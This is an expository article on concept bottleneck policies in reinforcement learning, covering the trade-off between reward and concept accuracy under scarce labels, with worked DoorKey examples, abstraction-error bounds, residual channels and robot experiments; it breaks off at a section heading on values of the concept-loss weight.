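# Balancing reward and concept accuracy in reinforcement learning with few concept labels

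## Policies that decide through human concepts

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that earns more reward. Today the program is usually a neural network that maps an image directly to an action, and nobody can tell from its weights why it chose that action. One remedy is to make the network first output a short list of concepts, which are properties of the state that a person can name and check, such as "the door is open" or "the key is in column 1". The network then chooses its action using only that list.

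An agent that decides through human concepts should earn reward and predict those concepts correctly. Learning the concepts requires correct values for them, and each value takes an annotator's time or a query to another model. Researchers have only recently begun to study how the two goals trade off when only a small share of states are labeled. The direct evidence comes from a handful of studies, mostly on simple games. In most of them, the labels come from the game's own code, which already contains the true values.

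### States, actions and rewards

At each step, the agent receives a state *s* from its environment, chooses an action *a*, and gets a reward *r*. (Strictly, the state is the full situation, and the agent may see only part of it. "State" will mean either, since the difference seldom matters here.) A policy is the rule that maps states to actions, usually by giving each action a probability. The return is the sum of rewards over time, normally with later rewards discounted: *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …, with γ between 0 and 1. Training searches for a policy with a high expected return.

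The running example is DoorKey, a small grid world. According to the Farama Foundation's *Door Key* page, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door with it and walk to a green goal square. The useful actions are turning left or right, moving forward, picking up an object and "toggling" the object ahead, which opens the door. Success earns a reward of 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ maximum steps), and failure earns 0. With a limit of 250 steps, an agent that finishes in 50 earns 0.82. The agent gets no reward for reaching the key or opening the door, so an untrained agent must complete the whole sequence by chance before it earns anything.

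Most of the studies train with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. In each round, the current policy plays for a fixed number of steps, often in several copies of the game at once. PPO then estimates each action's advantage, which is how much better the result was than a second learned function, the value function, had predicted for that state. Over several passes through the same batch of experience, it makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Repeated passes can change the policy too much, so PPO clips the objective. With the usual setting of 0.2, the objective stops rewarding increases in an action's probability once it has risen by a fifth within one round, for example from 0.50 to 0.60.

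### From image to concepts to action

A concept bottleneck policy splits the network in two and has the form

π(*s*) = *f*(*g*(*s*)).

The concept predictor *g* takes the state and outputs a value for each concept. The action head *f* takes those values and chooses the action. This design is called a "bottleneck" because *f* has no other access to the state. It is a stronger arrangement than a network that predicts concepts alongside its main output. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) point out that changing a predicted concept in such a network does not change the final output, because the output is not computed from the concepts.

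*LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024) uses twelve concepts for DoorKey. The table lists them for one invented state. The agent stands in a narrow room, facing up, with the key two squares above it and a closed door in the wall to its right. Columns and rows are numbered from the top left corner, starting at 0 with the outer wall.

| Concept | True value | Predictor's output |
|---|---|---|
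| Agent's column | 1 | 1 |
| Agent's row | 3 | 3 |
| Direction the agent faces | up | right |
| Key's column | 1 | 1 |
| Key's row | 1 | 1 |
| Door's column | 2 | 2 |
| Door's row | 2 | 2 |
| Door open | no | no |
| Square to the right blocked | yes | yes |
| Square to the left blocked | yes | yes |
| Square below blocked | yes | yes |
| Square above blocked | no | no |

The predictor *g* takes the image of the grid and outputs twelve concept values. Given the true values, a well-trained action head *f* would move the agent forward, towards the key. Here *g* gets one value wrong and outputs that the agent is facing right. The key is above the agent, so an agent facing right should turn left, and *f* outputs that action. Because the agent was already facing the key, the turn leaves it facing a wall. The action looks like a mistake on its own, but anyone who checks the twelve values can see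 that it was right for the predicted concepts and that the error is in *g*.

The list has no entry for "the agent is carrying the key", although a policy needs this information before it sends the agent to the door. Presumably the policy infers it from the key's coordinates. Someone has to choose which concepts to include for every environment, and other lists are possible. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) divides the same twelve features into 44 yes-or-no concepts.

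Four other environments recur in the experiments:

- **PixelCartPole:** the agent keeps a pole upright on a moving cart, working from images; the concepts are the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity.
- **DynamicObstacles:** a grid world from the same family as DoorKey, in which the agent must reach a green square without hitting moving obstacles, and a collision brings a large penalty and ends the episode, as the Farama Foundation's *Dynamic Obstacles* page explains.
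- **Boxing:** an Atari game in which two boxers, seen from above, score by landing punches; the concepts describe where the boxers are and how they move.
- **Pong:** the Atari version of table tennis, with concepts for the positions and movements of the ball and the two paddles.

In PixelCartPole and the two Atari games, some concepts cannot be determined from a single frame. A still frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not how fast it is moving, so the predictor needs at least two frames in a row.

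### Concept error, label error and intervention

Concept error measures how far the predictor's concepts are from the true ones. For discrete concepts, it is one minus accuracy. In the state above, the predictor has one of twelve values wrong, an error of about 0.083. Over 100 states, which hold 1,200 values, 60 wrong values would give a concept error of 0.05. For continuous concepts, it is the mean squared error. If the predictor in PixelCartPole puts the cart at 0.3 when it is at 0.5, misses the pole's angle by 0.1, and gets both velocities right, the squared errors are 0.04, 0.01, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.0125.

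These two scales are unrelated, so a concept error of 0.05 in DoorKey can't be compared with one of 0.05 in PixelCartPole. The average also weights every concept equally. The mistaken direction in the example delays the agent by a couple of steps, but a mistake about the door's row at that same moment, before the agent has fetched the key, might not delay it at all.

Label error measures how far the annotator's labels are from the truth. Suppose an annotator fills in the twelve values for 100 states and gets 60 of the 1,200 wrong, often by marking an open door as closed. The label error is 0.05. A predictor that reproduced all of these labels, mistakes included, would have a concept error of 0.05 on those states, but scoring it against the labels alone would show no error. In most of the experiments, the labels come from the game's code, so label error is zero. This will rarely be true elsewhere.

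In an intervention, the experimenter replaces a predicted concept with its true value or another chosen value and observes the resulting action. In the example, overwriting "right" with "up" changes the action from turning left to moving forward. Koh and colleagues stress that an intervention changes the model's value for a concept, not the concept in reality, so setting "door open" to "yes" does not open the door. Ye and colleagues show this intervention in DoorKey, where it changes the agent's action.

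People intervene to repair or to diagnose. In repair, a person notices a wrong concept while the agent is running and corrects it. Niko Grupen's thesis, *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), gives an example of diagnosis from a cooking game for two agents. Grupen overwrote everything each agent predicted about its teammate. Reward collapsed for a pair that had divided up the work but held steady for a pair that cooked separately at opposite ends of the kitchen. Repair and diagnosis both require the predicted concepts to match their names. Koh and colleagues warn that if concept accuracy is low, there is no reason to expect a meaningful result from an intervention.

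### Why labels are scarce, and what counts as one

In image classification the dataset is fixed, so its concepts need to be labelled only once, though this can be a large job. Koh and colleagues used 11,788 photographs of birds, each with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour, and 36,369 data points from knee X-rays, each with ten clinical concepts. Because the original bird annotations were noisy, they took a majority vote within each species and gave every bird of that species the same attributes. With 200 species, this reduced the number of attribute labels to determine to 22,400.

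A reinforcement learning agent generates its own data, and a training run of four million steps passes through four million states, many of them near-duplicates. At ten seconds a state, a person could label 300 of them in 50 minutes, but labelling them all would take about 11,000 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

Labelling a random sample in advance would reduce the number of labels, but the sample would not stay representative, because the agent visits different states as it improves. Early in a DoorKey run, the agent wanders around the first room and rarely opens the door, so a sample from that period contains almost no open doors and very little of the second room. Hundreds of thousands of steps later, the agent gets through the door in most episodes and spends much of its time in states for which the predictor has been trained on almost no labels. The predictor's mistakes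 also affect which states the agent visits, because every action depends on the predicted concepts and helps determine the next state. Labels therefore have to be collected during training, from states the current policy reaches, and in limited number. The label budget, *B*, is the maximum number of states the training procedure may ask to have labelled.

"One label" can mean one concept value or one state with all its concept values. In LICORICE, the training procedure of Ye and colleagues, it means one state, because the algorithm sends a state to the annotator and stores it with the complete list of concepts that comes back. Ye and colleagues also count four million labels for an older method that needs a label at every step of a four-million-step run, which fits this reading. A budget of 300 labels in DoorKey therefore means 300 states and 3,600 single values, or 13,200 if one counts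 the 44 yes-or-no concepts of Raman and colleagues. Work on images often counts single values instead. In *Concepts Worth Having* (2026), an image-model study, 60 face photographs with 39 concepts each count as 2,340 annotations. Without conversion, budgets from the two literatures can differ by a factor of ten or more for the same amount of work.

### Where the idea comes from

Models that first predict named attributes and then use them to predict the answer date back to at least 2009, when they were used to recognize faces and animals. Networks that went directly from pixels to the answer soon began to displace them, and people came to believe that making a model interpretable made it less accurate. In 2020, Koh and colleagues revived the design with modern networks, named it the "concept bottleneck model", and found it competitive with standard networks on the bird and X-ray tasks.

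Concept bottlenecks reached reinforcement learning through games with several agents, where the score makes it especially hard to tell what each agent is doing. Grupen, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-Based Understanding of Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, proposed concept bottleneck policies at a workshop and used interventions to test whether agents were cooperating. Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built a similar design for teams of robots playing tag, apparently independently, since they knew of no earlier use of concepts in reinforcement learning. Some of their models had a residual channel, a set of extra unnamed units that carry information past the concepts to the action head. Both groups added a penalty for wrong concepts to the ordinary training objective. Both also assumed that concept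 labels were available. Grupen and colleagues assumed an environment that provides the true concepts at every step, and Zabounidis and colleagues assumed an "oracle" function that computes them from whatever the agent observes. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, later chained several bottleneck layers together.

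Ye and colleagues dropped the assumption that concept labels are freely available. They posted LICORICE in July 2024 and presented it at ICLR in 2025. By their account, it was the first study to train concept-based agents with a limited number of labels. Their method alternates between learning concepts and learning actions, and needs labels only for selected states.

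## Why reward and concept accuracy can conflict

A concept bottleneck policy can earn less reward than an unrestricted policy because the list of concepts may leave out something the task requires, or because the predictor may get the listed concepts wrong. If the list is complete and every prediction is correct, reward and concept accuracy need not conflict, because the action head has enough information to act as well as any policy could. Training may still fail to find the best behaviour for reasons unrelated to the concepts.

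A list of concepts is complete for a task if all states with the same concept values share a best action. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) define the idea for prediction tasks, such as naming the bird in a photograph. They call a list incomplete if H(*Y* | *C*) > 0, meaning someone who knew the true value of every concept *C* would still be unsure of the answer *Y*. They treat incomplete lists as the realistic case.

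### DoorKey without "door open"

If the designer of the DoorKey list leaves out "door open", little changes, because the blocked-square concepts partly replace it. Ye and colleagues count a closed door as blocked, so "square to the right blocked" still shows whether a door on the agent's right is open. If the designer also leaves out the four blocked-square concepts, seven remain: the agent's column, row and direction, and the columns and rows of the key and the door.

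When the agent is next to the door, facing it with the key in hand, the seven true values are the same whether the door is closed or open. The best action differs, because the agent should toggle a closed door and walk through an open one. An action head that receives only these values must respond to both situations in the same way. If it always moves forward, the agent pushes against the closed door until time runs out and gets a reward of 0. If it always toggles, the reward is also 0, because the agent keeps opening and closing the door. The same action does both, as the Farama Foundation explains on its page for a related door-opening task.

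An agent that picks between the two actions at random does much better. If it toggles with probability *p* and otherwise moves forward, getting through a closed door takes 1/*p* + 2/(1 − *p*) steps on average. The first term is the wait for the door to open. The second is the time from then until the agent steps through, including any time spent reopening the door after shutting it by mistake. The best choice is *p* ≈ 0.41, which gives about 5.8 steps, compared with 2 for an agent that knows the state of the door. With a limit of 250 steps, the extra 3.8 steps reduce the reward by only 0.014. An agent missing this concept can therefore lose all of its reward if it doesn't randomise, but very little if it does.

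Training on reward pushes the predictor to recover even that small amount. Once the agent holds the key, the key's row no longer matters, so the predictor could output row 1 when the door is closed and row 3 when it is open. The action head could learn this code and always choose the right action, while anyone reading the concepts would learn something false about the key. No accurate code could replace it. The true values are identical in the two states, so any output that distinguishes them must be wrong in at least one. This is the basic conflict between reward and concept accuracy. (A predictor that outputs decimals or probabilities can pass on the same signal through much smaller errors, which is a form of leakage.)

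When the concept list is complete, prediction errors create a milder conflict, because fixing one usually helps the agent earn reward too. But a predictor trained on few labels cannot get everything right, and which errors to fix first can depend on the goal, because concept error counts every value equally while some errors affect reward more than others.

### A bound on the lost reward

Raman and colleagues measure gaps in a concept list with ideas from state abstraction, the theory of when a program can treat different situations as one. They start from *Q*(*s*, *a*), the expected return of an agent that takes action *a* in state *s* and plays as well as possible afterwards. The Q-distance between two states is the largest difference between their Q-values for any single action:

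*D*(*s*, *s*′) = maxₐ |*Q*(*s*, *a*) − *Q*(*s*′, *a*)|.

The abstraction error of a concept list, ε, is the largest Q-distance between any two states with the same concept values. If the list separates every pair of states whose Q-values differ, ε is 0. Now merge all the states that share their concept values, find the best policy for this simplified game, and let that policy play the real game. From any starting state, its expected return falls short of the best possible by at most

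2ε / (1 − γ)².

The bound comes from *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017), which proves it in three steps. Merging states whose Q-values differ by up to ε can shift the Q-values of the simplified game by up to ε/(1 − γ), because the distortion can recur at every step and 1 + γ + γ² + … adds up to 1/(1 − γ). These Q-values may be too high by that amount for one action and too low by the same amount for the best action, so the agent may choose an action that is worse than the best by 2ε/(1 − γ). It may make such a choice at every step, which multiplies the possible loss by a second factor of 1/(1 − γ).

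The bound guarantees nothing at ordinary values of γ and ε. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, it is 0.02 ÷ 0.0001 = 200. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, as Abel and colleagues assume, no policy can have a return above 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so the agent could earn no reward and still satisfy the bound. Abel and colleagues note that the bound is meaningless once it reaches 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, it is informative only when ε is below 0.005. To guarantee a loss of at most a tenth of the maximum return, ε would have to be 0.0005 or less.

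DoorKey shows why the bound has to allow for a large loss. In a version where the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, suppose the agent is at the door and needs five moves to reach the goal if the door is open. With γ = 0.99, the Q-value of moving forward is 0.961 if the door is open and 0.941 if it is closed, because pushing once against a closed door only delays the goal. The Q-values of the other actions differ by less, so the Q-distance is about 0.02. In the simplified game, moving forward sometimes gets the agent through the door and toggling never does, so the best policy always moves forward. In the real game, an agent with this policy stays at the closed door forever and loses its entire expected return of 0.95. A Q-value is the expected return from one move followed by optimal play, but an agent that cannot tell the two states apart repeats the wrong move every time.

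### Which concepts to keep

Abstraction error is more useful for comparing concept lists than for guaranteeing a level of reward. Raman and colleagues use it this way in Decision-Relevant Selection (DRS), an algorithm that picks a fixed number of concepts from a list of candidates. They first train a policy that doesn't use concepts, along with a network that estimates Q-values, and run the policy to collect pairs of states. A set of concepts separates a pair if at least one concept has different values in the two states. DRS looks for the set that separates the most pairs, giving more weight to pairs with a large Q-distance. The set must also separate at least 75% of the pairs in which the best actions differ. If no set of the allowed size can do this, DRS lowers the threshold by five percentage points and tries again.

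Raman and colleagues prove that one version of DRS, which processes pairs strictly in order of Q-distance, finds the concepts with the smallest possible abstraction error for a given list length. They dropped the strict ordering in their experiments because it lowered reward in CartPole, so the proof does not cover the algorithm they tested. Even in the version with the proof, if the estimated Q-values are off by up to δ, the abstraction error of the chosen list can be up to 4δ above the minimum.

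Their lemma on prediction errors is more discouraging. Suppose an adversary chooses the states where the predictor gets each concept wrong. The adversary can take the two states with the largest Q-distance in the game and, in one of them, flip every concept on which the two differ. The action head then receives identical values in both states, and the abstraction error is as large as it would be with no concepts. Errors in a single state are enough, so even a predictor with 99.9% accuracy has no worst-case guarantee. Real errors do not come from an adversary, but the lemma shows that average accuracy alone cannot bound the loss of reward, because the loss also depends on which states the errors occur in.

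Raman and colleagues tested DRS on DoorKey, CartPole, Pong, Boxing and a simulator in which the agent chooses insulin doses for a patient with diabetes. In the main comparison, each method kept a quarter of the candidate concepts. The alternatives to DRS chose concepts at random, chose those that varied most between states, or greedily chose those that best accounted for differences in Q-values.

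With true concept values, DRS earned more than the best alternative in four of the five environments: 159% more in CartPole, 44% more with insulin, 28% more in DoorKey and 5% more in Boxing. It did poorly in Pong. With predicted concepts, either DRS or a variant that takes each concept's accuracy into account was best or nearly best in all four games. (The insulin predictors made no errors, so that environment had no separate test.)

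Oddly, DRS did better in Pong with predicted concepts than with true ones. Raman and colleagues suggest that the selected concepts make good use of the predictor's uncertainty. Their action head received the predictor's raw scores instead of yes-or-no answers, and a raw score can carry more information than the concept it stands for. Replacing true concepts with predicted ones therefore changes how much information the action head can receive, as well as concept accuracy.

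In DoorKey, DRS kept 11 of the 44 yes-or-no concepts: three about the agent's direction, three about its position, two about blocked squares, and one each about the key's row, the door's row and whether the door was open. The greedy and most-variable methods kept none about direction, although an agent can't tell where "forward" leads without knowing which way it is facing. DRS also kept the door concept whose absence caused the problem in the example above.

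Raman and colleagues also varied the number of concepts and their accuracy together, which lets readers compare the two sources of lost reward. The table gives their CartPole results on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 is the highest possible reward.

| Number of concepts | Accuracy of the predictor | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | any level tested | at most 38 |
| any number tested | 85% | at most 43 |
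| 3 | 95% | 77 |

A high reward required both enough concepts and accurate ones. With only two concepts, the reward never exceeded 38 at any accuracy, and at 85% accuracy, it never exceeded 43 with any number of concepts. In DoorKey, more accurate concepts let the agent reach a given reward in fewer training steps, while more concepts raised the reward it could eventually reach. The accuracy needed depends on the environment. In DoorKey, 95% was enough for a reward of 93, but it was not enough for near-optimal reward in Pong or the insulin environment.

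Each predictor in these experiments learned from 50,000 steps of play, far more than the few hundred states a person might label in an hour, so the results don't show what happens when labels are scarce. With fewer labels, the predictors would probably be less accurate, and their errors would account for more of the lost reward. DRS also requires a good policy trained without concepts before the concept-based policy can be trained. This requirement is not very strict, since in DoorKey DRS still chose well when the first policy had trained for only 100,000 steps.

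The choice of concepts also affects how much interventions help. In a separate test, Raman and colleagues weakened most of the agents by cutting their training short, then corrected a random half of the concepts while the agents played. After correction, agents with concepts from DRS earned 87% more reward than the best alternative in DoorKey, 40% more in CartPole, 4% more in Pong and 0.5% more in Boxing. Much of this lead comes from the concepts rather than the corrections, since the DRS agents were also ahead before the corrections. In CartPole, correcting half of the concepts raised the DRS agents' reward by 7%, and correcting three quarters raised it by 30%.

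Raman and colleagues also give a proof that a list with a smaller abstraction error does at least as well under intervention, but they assume most of this result. Their assumptions are that such a list earns more reward when every concept is correct, and that the ranking of lists stays the same as accuracy improves.

### Letting information past the concepts

Adding a concept to the list works only if someone can name and label it. A residual channel avoids both requirements because it uses unnamed numbers to pass on information the list lacks. Zabounidis and colleagues compared policies with and without a residual channel. In their network, one layer turns an internal summary of the agent's observation into concept values, and a parallel layer turns the same summary into residual values. The action head receives both. They call policies with a residual channel "soft" and those without one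 "hard", so their hard policies are concept bottleneck policies.

A residual channel could carry a second copy of the concepts, which would let the action head ignore the named ones. Zabounidis and colleagues tried to prevent this by whitening the concept and residual values together. For each batch of experience, whitening subtracts each unit's average and then applies a linear transformation that makes the units uncorrelated, with equal variance. They used only two rounds of an iterative approximation because more rounds tended to destabilise training. Some correlation can therefore remain.

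Even perfect whitening would remove only linear relationships. For example, if a concept takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, its square is uncorrelated with it but still reveals whether the concept is 0. Successful interventions also do not prove that the separation worked. In *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (2023), correcting concepts improved predictions on three image datasets even in models whose residuals still contained concept information.

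The experiment used a game of tag between two teams of two, three or five robots. The attackers win if one of them reaches a goal area, and the defenders win if they tag every attacker or time runs out. A robot can tag an opponent that is close enough and in front of it. Only the defenders learned. The attackers followed one of three scripts, chosen at random: sweep up the left side, sweep up the right side, or act randomly. The policies received the robots' positions, velocities and orientations directly, so they did not have to learn from images.

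Zabounidis and colleagues chose five concepts for the defenders:

- **Range:** whether an attacker is close enough to tag, and in front of the defender.
- **Strategy:** which of the three scripts the attackers are following.
- **Target:** which attacker the defender should pursue.
- **Orientation:** the angle to each attacker.
- **Position:** the distance to each attacker.

The hard policy used all five concepts, and a baseline policy used none. The soft policy used only range, strategy and target, so any other information it needed about angles and distances had to come through its residual channel. The table gives the share of games the defenders won. "Corrected" means a program replaced wrong concept values with true ones at every step.

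| Setting | Hard | Hard, corrected | Soft | Soft, corrected | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 2 against 2 | 83% | 84% | 51% | 55% | 19% |
| Simulation, 3 against 3 | 74% | 80% | 55% | 57% | 16% |
| Simulation, 5 against 5 | 78% | 86% | 32% | 40% | 31% |
| Real robots, 2 against 2 | 25% | 95% | 10% | 0% | 35% |

Zabounidis and colleagues retrained the hard policy on shorter lists of concepts to see which ones mattered. Without orientation and position, its win rate with two robots on each side fell from 83% to 23%, close to the baseline's 19%. With only those two concepts, it still won 80% of the time. So orientation and position provided nearly all the useful information in the five concepts, and a list of only the other three was badly incomplete.

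The soft policy had the same three concepts as that weakened hard policy and differed only in its residual channel. It won 51% of its games, so the residual recovered a little under half of the lost wins. This figure is uncertain because it averages two training runs with very different results (a standard deviation of 35 percentage points). Some soft policies did about as well as the hard ones, but others did far worse. Zabounidis and colleagues report that the soft policies failed to learn at all with five robots a side.

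Reward alone cannot measure how much a policy with a residual channel relies on its concepts. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) makes this point for prediction tasks. Models with such a channel often match the accuracy of unrestricted networks regardless of which concepts they use, so high accuracy doesn't show that the concepts matter. The paper proposes a separate score for how much the channel reduces interpretability.

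### When a bottleneck raises reward

In simulation, the hard policy won far more often than the baseline at every team size, so a bottleneck can raise reward as well as limit it. Zabounidis and colleagues were not surprised, because they had designed the concepts to contain enough information for the task, and training the network to predict them pushed it to learn that information.

The hard policy also had help from the concepts that the baseline never had. A program supplied true concept values throughout ten million steps of training, and some of those values encoded useful tactics. The target concept, for example, starts with the nearest attacker and stays with it until someone tags it, which keeps a defender from wavering between two opponents. The strategy concept identifies the attackers' script, which the defenders would otherwise have to work out from the attackers' movements. A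 fairer baseline would learn to predict the same concepts without having to base its actions on them. The experiment shows that good concepts with unlimited labels can help an agent learn, but it does not show that the narrow channel itself helps.

In simulation, intervening on the concepts changed behaviour in the expected ways. When the experimenters fixed the strategy concept at "left" or "right", the defenders moved to that side. When they fixed the range concept at "in range", the defenders tried to tag much more often. When they gave both defenders the same target, the team won less often.

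### Correcting concepts on real robots

Zabounidis and colleagues then ran the two-against-two policies on small wheeled robots, without further training. Real robots accelerate and turn differently from simulated ones, and the concept predictor became much less accurate. The hard policy's concept error rose from 0.11 to 0.81 for the attackers' positions and from 0.10 to 3.48 for their orientations. Its win rate fell to 25%, below the baseline's 35%. The baseline had learned to drive in circles while constantly trying to tag, whatever its opponents did, so the move to real robots hardly affected it.

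When a program corrected every concept, the hard policy won 19 of 20 games (95%), up from 5 (25%). This was the study's only statistically significant gain from intervention. The policy's action head still worked well, so the low win rate without correction came from the predictor's errors. The corrected policy also did better than in simulation, perhaps because real attackers could not move and turn as fast as simulated ones.

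The soft policy's win rate fell from 10% to 0% after correction. Zabounidis and colleagues suspect the cause was the residual channel, which carried distorted information that nobody could correct. However, the soft policy also had no orientation or position concepts to correct. One of their tests helps separate these explanations. When they corrected only range, strategy and target in the hard policy, it won 20% of its games, less than it had won without correction. Most of the gap between the hard policy's 95% and the soft policy's 0% therefore seems to come from which concepts the program could correct. The remaining difference is 4 wins in 20 against none, which is too small to tell us much about the residual channel.

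Correcting more concepts did not always help the hard policy either. It won 80% of its games with only orientation and position corrected, but 60% when the program corrected range and target as well. Correcting strategy too raised this to 95%. Zabounidis and colleagues think correcting range and target made the predictor worse at recognising the attackers' strategy. With 20 games per test, the drop from 80% to 60% is four games and could be chance.

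A residual channel in a policy gives a theoretical reason to expect such setbacks. Suppose a predictor often confuses open and closed doors in certain states, and a residual unit learns to signal "reverse the door value" in those states. The agent then chooses the right action even though the concept is wrong. If a person corrects the concept but leaves the residual unit unchanged, the action head reverses a correct value and chooses the wrong action. Verghese and colleagues prove that the harm from correcting concepts in this way can be arbitrarily large. It can occur even when a policy meets two conditions that earlier work had proposed as safeguards: the residual holds almost all the task information that the concepts lack, and each concept's own information stays in its own value.

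In experiments on prediction tasks by Verghese and colleagues, correcting a model's concepts tended to do more harm when the concept list was less complete. Training the model to do well after someone corrects all its concepts reduced the harm from full correction, but did not reliably prevent harm when a person corrected only some of them, which is more likely in practice. Verghese and colleagues therefore added a penalty for any correction along the way that makes the prediction worse. Together, the two training terms greatly reduced the harm from partial corrections without lowering accuracy on the concepts or the task.

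Another remedy is to let the residual change when someone corrects a concept. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) do this in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* by modelling the concepts and residual values as one Gaussian distribution and learning how they vary together. When a person corrects a concept, the model updates each residual value to its expected value given the correction. Whitening, by contrast, tries to remove the correlations that this update depends on. If the residual were independent of the concepts, a correction would not change it. They tested the method on photographs of birds and other animals after cutting the concept lists from 112 to 22 and from 85 to 9. It predicted more accurately than the competing concept-based models, and correcting its concepts still improved its predictions.

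## The weight on the concept loss

Training on reward can teach a predictor to output false concepts, like the wrong key row in the DoorKey example. Most methods counter this by adding a penalty for wrong concepts to the ordinary training loss:

L = L_RL + λL_C

L_RL is the loss that the reinforcement learning algorithm already minimises. In PPO, it consists mainly of the clipped objective with its sign reversed and the error of the value function. L_C is the concept loss, and the concept weight λ sets how much it counts. L_C is usually the squared error for continuous concepts and the cross-entropy for discrete ones. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor assigned to the true value, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69. Accuracy would not work as a loss because a tiny change to the network's weights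 normally leaves accuracy unchanged, so training would have no gradient to follow.

### Which part of the network learns from which loss

Training adjusts each weight in the direction that lowers L, and the gradient (∇) gives that direction. The concept loss depends on the predictor but not on the action head, so the two parts get different gradients:

- **Action head *f*:** ∇L_RL
- **Concept predictor *g*:** ∇L_RL + λ∇L_C

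The action head learns only from reward, so λ affects it only indirectly, by changing the concept values it receives. The predictor learns from both losses. The reward gradient reaches it through the action head and pushes each concept value in the direction that makes well-rewarded actions more likely, regardless of what the concept means. In some designs, such as the robot tag network of Zabounidis and colleagues, the value function also takes the concept layer as input, so its errors change the predictor too.

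Only labelled states produce a concept gradient, so in a run of four million steps with 300 labelled states, nearly every state gives the predictor only a reward gradient. The effective weight on the concept loss also depends on how the code averages it. If one state in a hundred has a label and the code averages over the whole batch, the effective weight is λ/100. Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, avoid this in an image classifier by dividing by the number of labels present. With concept labels on 5% of the training images, their classifier stayed within 1.6 percentage points of its accuracy with full annotation. But 300 states in four million is a much smaller share, less than 0.01%.

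Another way to combine the two aims would be to reward the agent for accurate concepts. In *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, Grupen kept concept error out of both the reward and the advantage estimates so that agents would not learn to avoid states whose concepts are hard to predict. A DoorKey agent rewarded for concept accuracy might do well by standing in a corner, where all twelve concepts are easy to predict. A separate concept loss instead trains the predictor on whatever states the agent visits.

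### A one-number example

Suppose the concept "door open" has the true value 0 in some state, but the action head would earn the most reward if the predictor output *x* = 1. A simple loss for this conflict is

(*x* − 1)² + λ*x*².

The first term stands for lost reward and the second for the concept loss. The derivative, 2(*x* − 1) + 2λ*x*, is zero at *x* = 1/(1 + λ).

| λ | Output *x* | Reward loss (*x* − 1)² | Concept loss *x*² |
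|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.008 |

At each of these solutions, lowering the concept loss by a small further amount would raise the reward loss by λ times that amount. Because λ relates training losses, it differs from the exchange rate *w*, which compares finished agents by their normalised reward and concept error.

As λ approaches 0, *x* approaches 1 and the concept loss stops affecting training. The network is then an ordinary black box with a narrow middle layer whose units have arbitrary names. As λ grows without limit, *x* approaches 0 and fitting the concept labels takes priority over reward, so reward only affects which predictor is selected among those that fit the labels equally well.

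That last freedom is small when every state has a label, but large when only 300 do. A big network can fit 300 labelled states in many ways, and the reward gradient can push it towards one that gives false values for the unlabelled states. In the example, a state without a label has no second term, so *x* = 1 at every λ unless the predictor generalises from labelled states. Raising λ therefore can't fully make up for missing labels.

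### Training the two parts together or separately

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training a concept bottleneck on their bird photographs and knee X-rays:

- **Independent:** the predictor learns from concept labels, and the final part of the network learns from the true concepts. They meet only once training is over.
- **Sequential:** the predictor learns first, and the final part then learns from its predictions, so it can adapt to the predictor's mistakes.
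- **Joint:** both parts learn together from the weighted sum.

They describe sequential training as the limit of joint training for very large λ, and a standard network without concept labels as the limit for λ near 0. For joint training, they tried a range of values and kept the one with the highest task accuracy among models whose concept accuracy was still high, which was λ = 1 for the X-rays and λ = 0.01 for the birds. In the table, X-ray errors are root mean squared errors, with arthritis severity on a scale from 0 to 3. Bird errors are the percentage of wrong answers.

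| Training | X-rays, severity | X-rays, concepts | Birds, species | Birds, concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | – | 17.5% | – |

On the X-rays, there was little trade-off between task accuracy and concept accuracy. All three bottlenecks did at least as well as the standard network, and their concept errors were similar. On the birds, learning the concepts first lowered accuracy by about seven percentage points. Joint training recovered most of this without increasing the concept error. Koh and colleagues did find some trade-off on the birds across the full range of λ, since models with a low enough λ made fewer species errors.

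*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer trade-off when classifying 15 bird species from photographs with written descriptions. With the smaller of two base networks, independent training gave a concept error of 0.121 and an accuracy of 66.2%, while the paper's own jointly trained model had a concept error of 0.200 and an accuracy of 79.3%. Joint training doesn't account for the whole difference, because that model also had a more flexible final layer and a penalty for leakage.

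A low λ can also make concept corrections useless. For most of the X-ray models of Koh and colleagues, replacing two predicted concepts with their true values reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. For a joint model with λ = 0.01, the same kind of replacement slightly increased the error. That model's concept values no longer matched the concepts they were named after, and the final part of the network had learned to use the mismatched values.

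Corrections helped the independent models most, because their final part was trained on true concepts. Without corrections, these models had a slightly higher error on the X-rays. If people will correct the agent often, a higher λ or separate training may therefore be better than the setting that scores best without corrections.

### Values of λ in reinforcement learning

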